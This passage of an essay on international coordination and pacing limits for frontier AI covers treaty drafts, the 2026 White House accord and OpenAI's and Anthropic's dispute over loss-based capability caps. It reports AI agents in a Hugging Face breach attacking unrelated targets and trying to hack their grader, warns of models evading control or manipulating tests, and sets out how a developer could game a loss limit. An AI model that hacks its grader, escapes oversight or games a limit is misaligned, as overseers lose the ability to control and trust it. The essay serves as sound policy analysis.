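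1. Governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance. The drafts fix the main obligations and the language, and include red lines for unacceptable risks.
2. Negotiators divide each draft into modules, so that they can choose the parts that fit the crisis.
3. When someone crosses a line, existing institutions start a protocol that everybody already knows. For example, AI help with designing a biological weapon might trigger a duty to report the threat.

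Their model is an American-led amendment that added gases called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase the gases down.

Focal point theory gives a reason to expect this to help. A crisis leaves little time for proposals, so a draft that every government has already seen has an advantage over a new one. Schelling's respondents followed a proposal that arrived just before communication ended, and they accepted a mediator's figures almost without argument.

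Wilkinson and colleagues make much of the case against the plan themselves. They write that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training. Yet governments would have to agree on key obligations even for a first draft. They reply that this is easier in calm conditions if negotiators postpone the questions of enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs. Those questions largely determine whether each side is better off keeping the agreement than breaking it, so postponing them could leave a draft that nobody has reason to follow.

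A crisis may not bring governments together, either. Covid-19 was global and urgent, but countries disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The 2008 financial crisis led to new international banking rules, partly, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, because it hurt the major economies alike and because the necessary institutions already existed. Governments could respond to an AI accident in one country more as they did to Covid-19. A rival country might blame the developer and see an opportunity to get ahead.

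The modules make a treaty easier to adapt, but they also offer several lines, and each government can prefer the one that burdens it least. A single draft with one line would stand out more, but it might not fit the crisis that happens.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues against waiting for a disaster, because it may be too late to intervene once a model can replicate on its own or evade control. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the United States and China to agree on early warning signs and to slow down or pause specified work when they appear. The signs might include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in the use of computing power.

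This would give governments more time, but it brings back the problem of degree, because "rapid", "sophisticated" and "unusual" all need a numerical threshold or someone to judge them. Nobody knows how close to danger each sign is, which is the same difficulty that players had with uncertain climate thresholds. Wagman answers that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, to make compliance worthwhile. Some of the signs would make cheating easier to detect. For instance, inspectors could measure computing power more easily than they could judge a model's intentions.

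### Sharp wording and wide acceptance

| Line | Could others recognise a breach? | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 (2023)** | Only roughly, and mostly after training | Tens of thousands of individuals |
| **The Beijing lines (2024)** | Perhaps for self-copying, with difficulty for the rest | A group of scientists |
| **The Seoul thresholds (2024)** | Mostly from inside the company, and by its own definition | 20 companies; 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds |
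| **Human control of nuclear use (2024)** | The meaning is clear, but nobody can inspect | The United States and China, each in writing |
| **Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)** | No, because it chose no line | More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations |
| **No superintelligence yet (2025)** | Probably too late | More than 100,000 individuals |
| **AI Dialogue and incident channel (2026)** | Nothing to breach beyond failing to talk | The United States and China, each in writing |
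| **Human involvement in military decisions (2026)** | It depends on which version applies | The United States and China, according to an American official |

Counting signatures can be misleading, because an agreement needs the support of the parties who would have to keep it. For a limit on AI development, those parties are a small number of companies and at least two governments. A promise from OpenAI or the Chinese government would therefore do more to secure a limit than the 100,000 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence.

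Companies and governments have mostly accepted wordings that postponed the hard choice. At Seoul, the companies agreed to set thresholds and then picked different ones. The organisers of the Global Call thought they would lose their coalition if they proposed a specific line. They may have been right, but nobody tested this by circulating two versions.

The nuclear line is the main exception. Both governments put it in writing, and its central meaning is clear. They also had to give up little to agree to it, and experiments suggest that focal points work best under that condition. The nuclear line doesn't limit how capable AI may become, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the leading developers to give up what they are trying to build.

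## Pacing proposals and a shared capability measure, 2026

In 2026 some of the leading developers looked for a less demanding limit than giving up superintelligence. They called it pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In July their employees said in general terms that they wanted to be able to slow down together. By December two rival companies were arguing in public about what to measure.

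### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, said that the world might need to gain time to deal with emerging risks, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it proposed no limit.

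John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". "Common knowledge" is the right term for what the statement added. An OpenAI researcher who worried about the pace of progress could already guess that people at Anthropic worried too, but couldn't tell whether they knew that OpenAI's staff felt the same. With a public list of names, everyone can see who signed and knows that everyone else can see it too, as with the cook's announcement at the barbecue. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

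*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, includes 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI. These two companies supplied about three-quarters of the names. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, so rivals could learn little from those entries about whom to expect cooperation from. The signatures made a wish for tools common knowledge, but a developer deciding whether to observe a limit also needs to know whether its rivals will observe the same one.

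### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the breach at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

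He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

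Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any later promise, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He accepted that, because of the antitrust risk, some forms of the second step would be legally difficult and need government support.

Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so developers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He thought an extra year or two would now be very valuable, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. If that's right, the benefit of mutual restraint has grown since the first pause letter, and developers are now more likely to be in a stag hunt.

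Anthropic's own conduct was a mixed signal. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Before Anthropic delayed its next training run, a rival reading Amodei's essay therefore had reason to wonder whether the company itself would slow down.

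The same assessment was an early test of outside inspection. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected them. That may be enough for a limit to work, because rivals need to know only whether a company has crossed it. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an evaluator can give a clear yes or no only if the limit is simple.

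In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely and to pace the frontier more generally. Such limits require a measure of how fast AI capabilities are advancing, and companies had not agreed on one.

### The White House accord

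Six rivals did sign a common text that autumn. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories of 29 September as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They accepted four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

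- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of these is a limit on capability. A company could satisfy all four while training as fast as it liked, which helps explain why six competitors with different views on safety could sign. The accord created no legal duties either, although President Trump called it morally binding. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could support the same document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it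 as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

It did contain two things a later agreement could use. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step but has less access. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could discuss a shared limit at those meetings.

### How loss and perplexity work

Two months later OpenAI proposed a measure for such a limit. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model so that the token that does come next gets a higher probability. The loss is the average penalty on a test text that the model hasn't seen:

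loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before reading it. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because 1/2 × 1/8 equals 1/4 × 1/4. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

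Lower loss means a better model, so a ceiling on capability is a floor under the loss.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it.

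These are the main points on OpenAI's scale, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| **About 0.99** | GPT-3.5 |
| **About 0.91** | GPT-4 |
| **About 0.76** | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| **About 0.68 to 0.70** | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

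If the numbers are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76. It would be about 50 per cent in the last row.

Under the proposal, developers would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. A week later Pachocki told an interviewer, "We must establish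 a stopping point."

Loss has several advantages over training compute as a limit. A fixed loss limit would not become looser as efficiency improved. Loss also falls fairly predictably as compute increases, so a developer can estimate a run's final loss in advance and stop the run early if the estimate was wrong. And the text used to measure loss doesn't become too easy, as a set of exam questions does. METR's model testers have had growing trouble with this, as noted in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

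Like compute thresholds and the 2°C limit, a loss threshold doesn't mark a known point where danger begins. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, after seeing OpenAI's graph, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, nobody can say that a model at 0.69 is dangerous and one at 0.71 is not. The mathematical results at 0.76 make that number memorable, but developers learn what a model can do at a given loss only after somebody has reached it.

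### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he most wanted a pacing measure to help avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and he saw three drawbacks in using a loss-based limit for that purpose.

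Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| **Claude 3.6 Sonnet** | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
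| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. An agreement among developers never to go below a loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

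The index is Anthropic's own, which makes it somewhat less reliable as evidence against a competitor's proposal, but other evidence supports it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's public index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in between. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on frontier AI assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

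But loss is more informative about 2026 than about those years. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and another gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the pattern.

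Kaplan also objects that companies can change the number by altering how they set up the training or format the test. Even honest companies get different numbers for equally good predictions. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the other splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy.

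Deliberate manipulation is harder to remove. Suppose the agreed limit is a loss of 0.76 and a developer's model has a loss of 0.70, which makes it too capable. The developer could train it to give a probability of one in a million to some harmless token that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of 13.8, and the model's overall loss would rise to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.83. The model would then be within the limit but almost as useful as before. An inspector would probably notice such a crude trick, but there may be subtler ones.

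The last drawback would arise even if nobody cheated. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". One possible reason is that a system that learns from its scores can learn to pursue the score itself, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did when they tried to hack their grader. Such a limit could therefore produce AI that is nearly as capable as it would have been otherwise, but less trustworthy.

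Kaplan instead proposes using several measures together. According to oaoage, they would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also wants to involve embedded evaluators. His approach builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

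Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, read Kaplan as saying that OpenAI's limit would not work. That reading is too strong, since Kaplan wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. Pachocki had also allowed for measurements other than loss. The two companies disagree more about how much to rely on a single number than about whether to have a limit.

### How much a cap would slow progress

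On 30 November, four days before Kaplan's reply, an outside researcher put a figure on the gains that loss misses.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from the log-perplexity of the pretrained model and the release date of the finished one. The index draws on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) for putting scores from many tests on a single scale.

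Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release, so models improved in ways that perplexity does not capture. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, which puts the share that perplexity misses at about 52 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent.

If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Gains that would have taken two years would take up to nearly four, adding about as much time as Amodei hoped for. At the upper end of Ivanov's interval, the cap would add only eight months.

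Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to closed models. Under a cap, companies would also move money and staff to the methods still allowed, so progress at fixed perplexity would probably speed up. The study may also overstate progress, because some open-weight developers may have trained on the outputs of stronger models, and part of their gain would then depend on somebody else's pretraining. For its graph, OpenAI measured perplexity on code, which recent models see more of in training, but this seems less of a worry now that Ivanov has found much the same answer with code, web pages and other text.

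### One number or several

A single number is easier to recognise than a set of test results, and both companies already track this one. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own private code. A loss of 0.76 therefore has no known equivalent at Anthropic, and only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

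An outside evaluator could supply the common names by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring their loss per character. The text would have to stay secret because a company that trained on it would get a lower loss without having a better model. Ivanov's study shows that one researcher can make such comparisons when the weights are available. For closed models, the evaluator would need the kind of access Amodei proposed.

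A rule could also do without a common scale if each company promised not to go below its current pretraining loss. This would preserve the status quo and leave no figure to negotiate. But it would also keep the companies in their current order in pretraining, and those behind would have little reason to accept that.

Every measure places the burden on somebody different.

| Measure | Who would have to stop first | Who would have most room left |
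|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | The company with the largest runs | One with more efficient methods |
| **Pretraining loss** | The company with the best pretraining | One that relies on reinforcement learning |
| **Overall capability** | The company with the most capable model | Those behind it |
| **AI's share of AI research** | The company that has automated the most | One that relies more on people |

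OpenAI's proposal is not obviously self-serving, since its recent progress in pretraining would bring it closer to a limit. No one can tell whether it would reach that limit before Anthropic. This uncertainty may make agreement easier, because companies that don't know whom a limit favours have less reason to fight over it. That advantage could disappear as soon as an evaluator measured them on the same scale. In laboratory experiments, even small differences in payoff were enough to stop people from coordinating on a well-known label.

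Using several measures together would track the danger better and be harder to game, but it would give negotiators more to disagree about. One measure with three plausible limits gives the companies three options, while four such measures give them 81 combinations. The companies could reduce this problem by using loss as a first alarm and letting evaluators apply the other tests once a model reaches a set loss, but they would still have to agree on what result allows work to resume.

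OpenAI said it had hesitated to publish its curves because they gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow, and Anthropic did so 12 days after OpenAI's post. Each company has now disclosed valuable information without a contract requiring it, and each knows that the other takes the measure seriously. The curves also show rivals that progress is accelerating, which could make a company more afraid of falling behind.

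Neither company has promised to stop at a particular loss. OpenAI's two essays do not name an outside body to check whether a developer has crossed a limit or reached the monitoring milestone that would let it continue, so each company would judge itself on both. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord, whose other signatories include Google, Meta and xAI. No Chinese developer signed it, and a firm agreement among the American companies would still need the government support that Amodei asked for in September.
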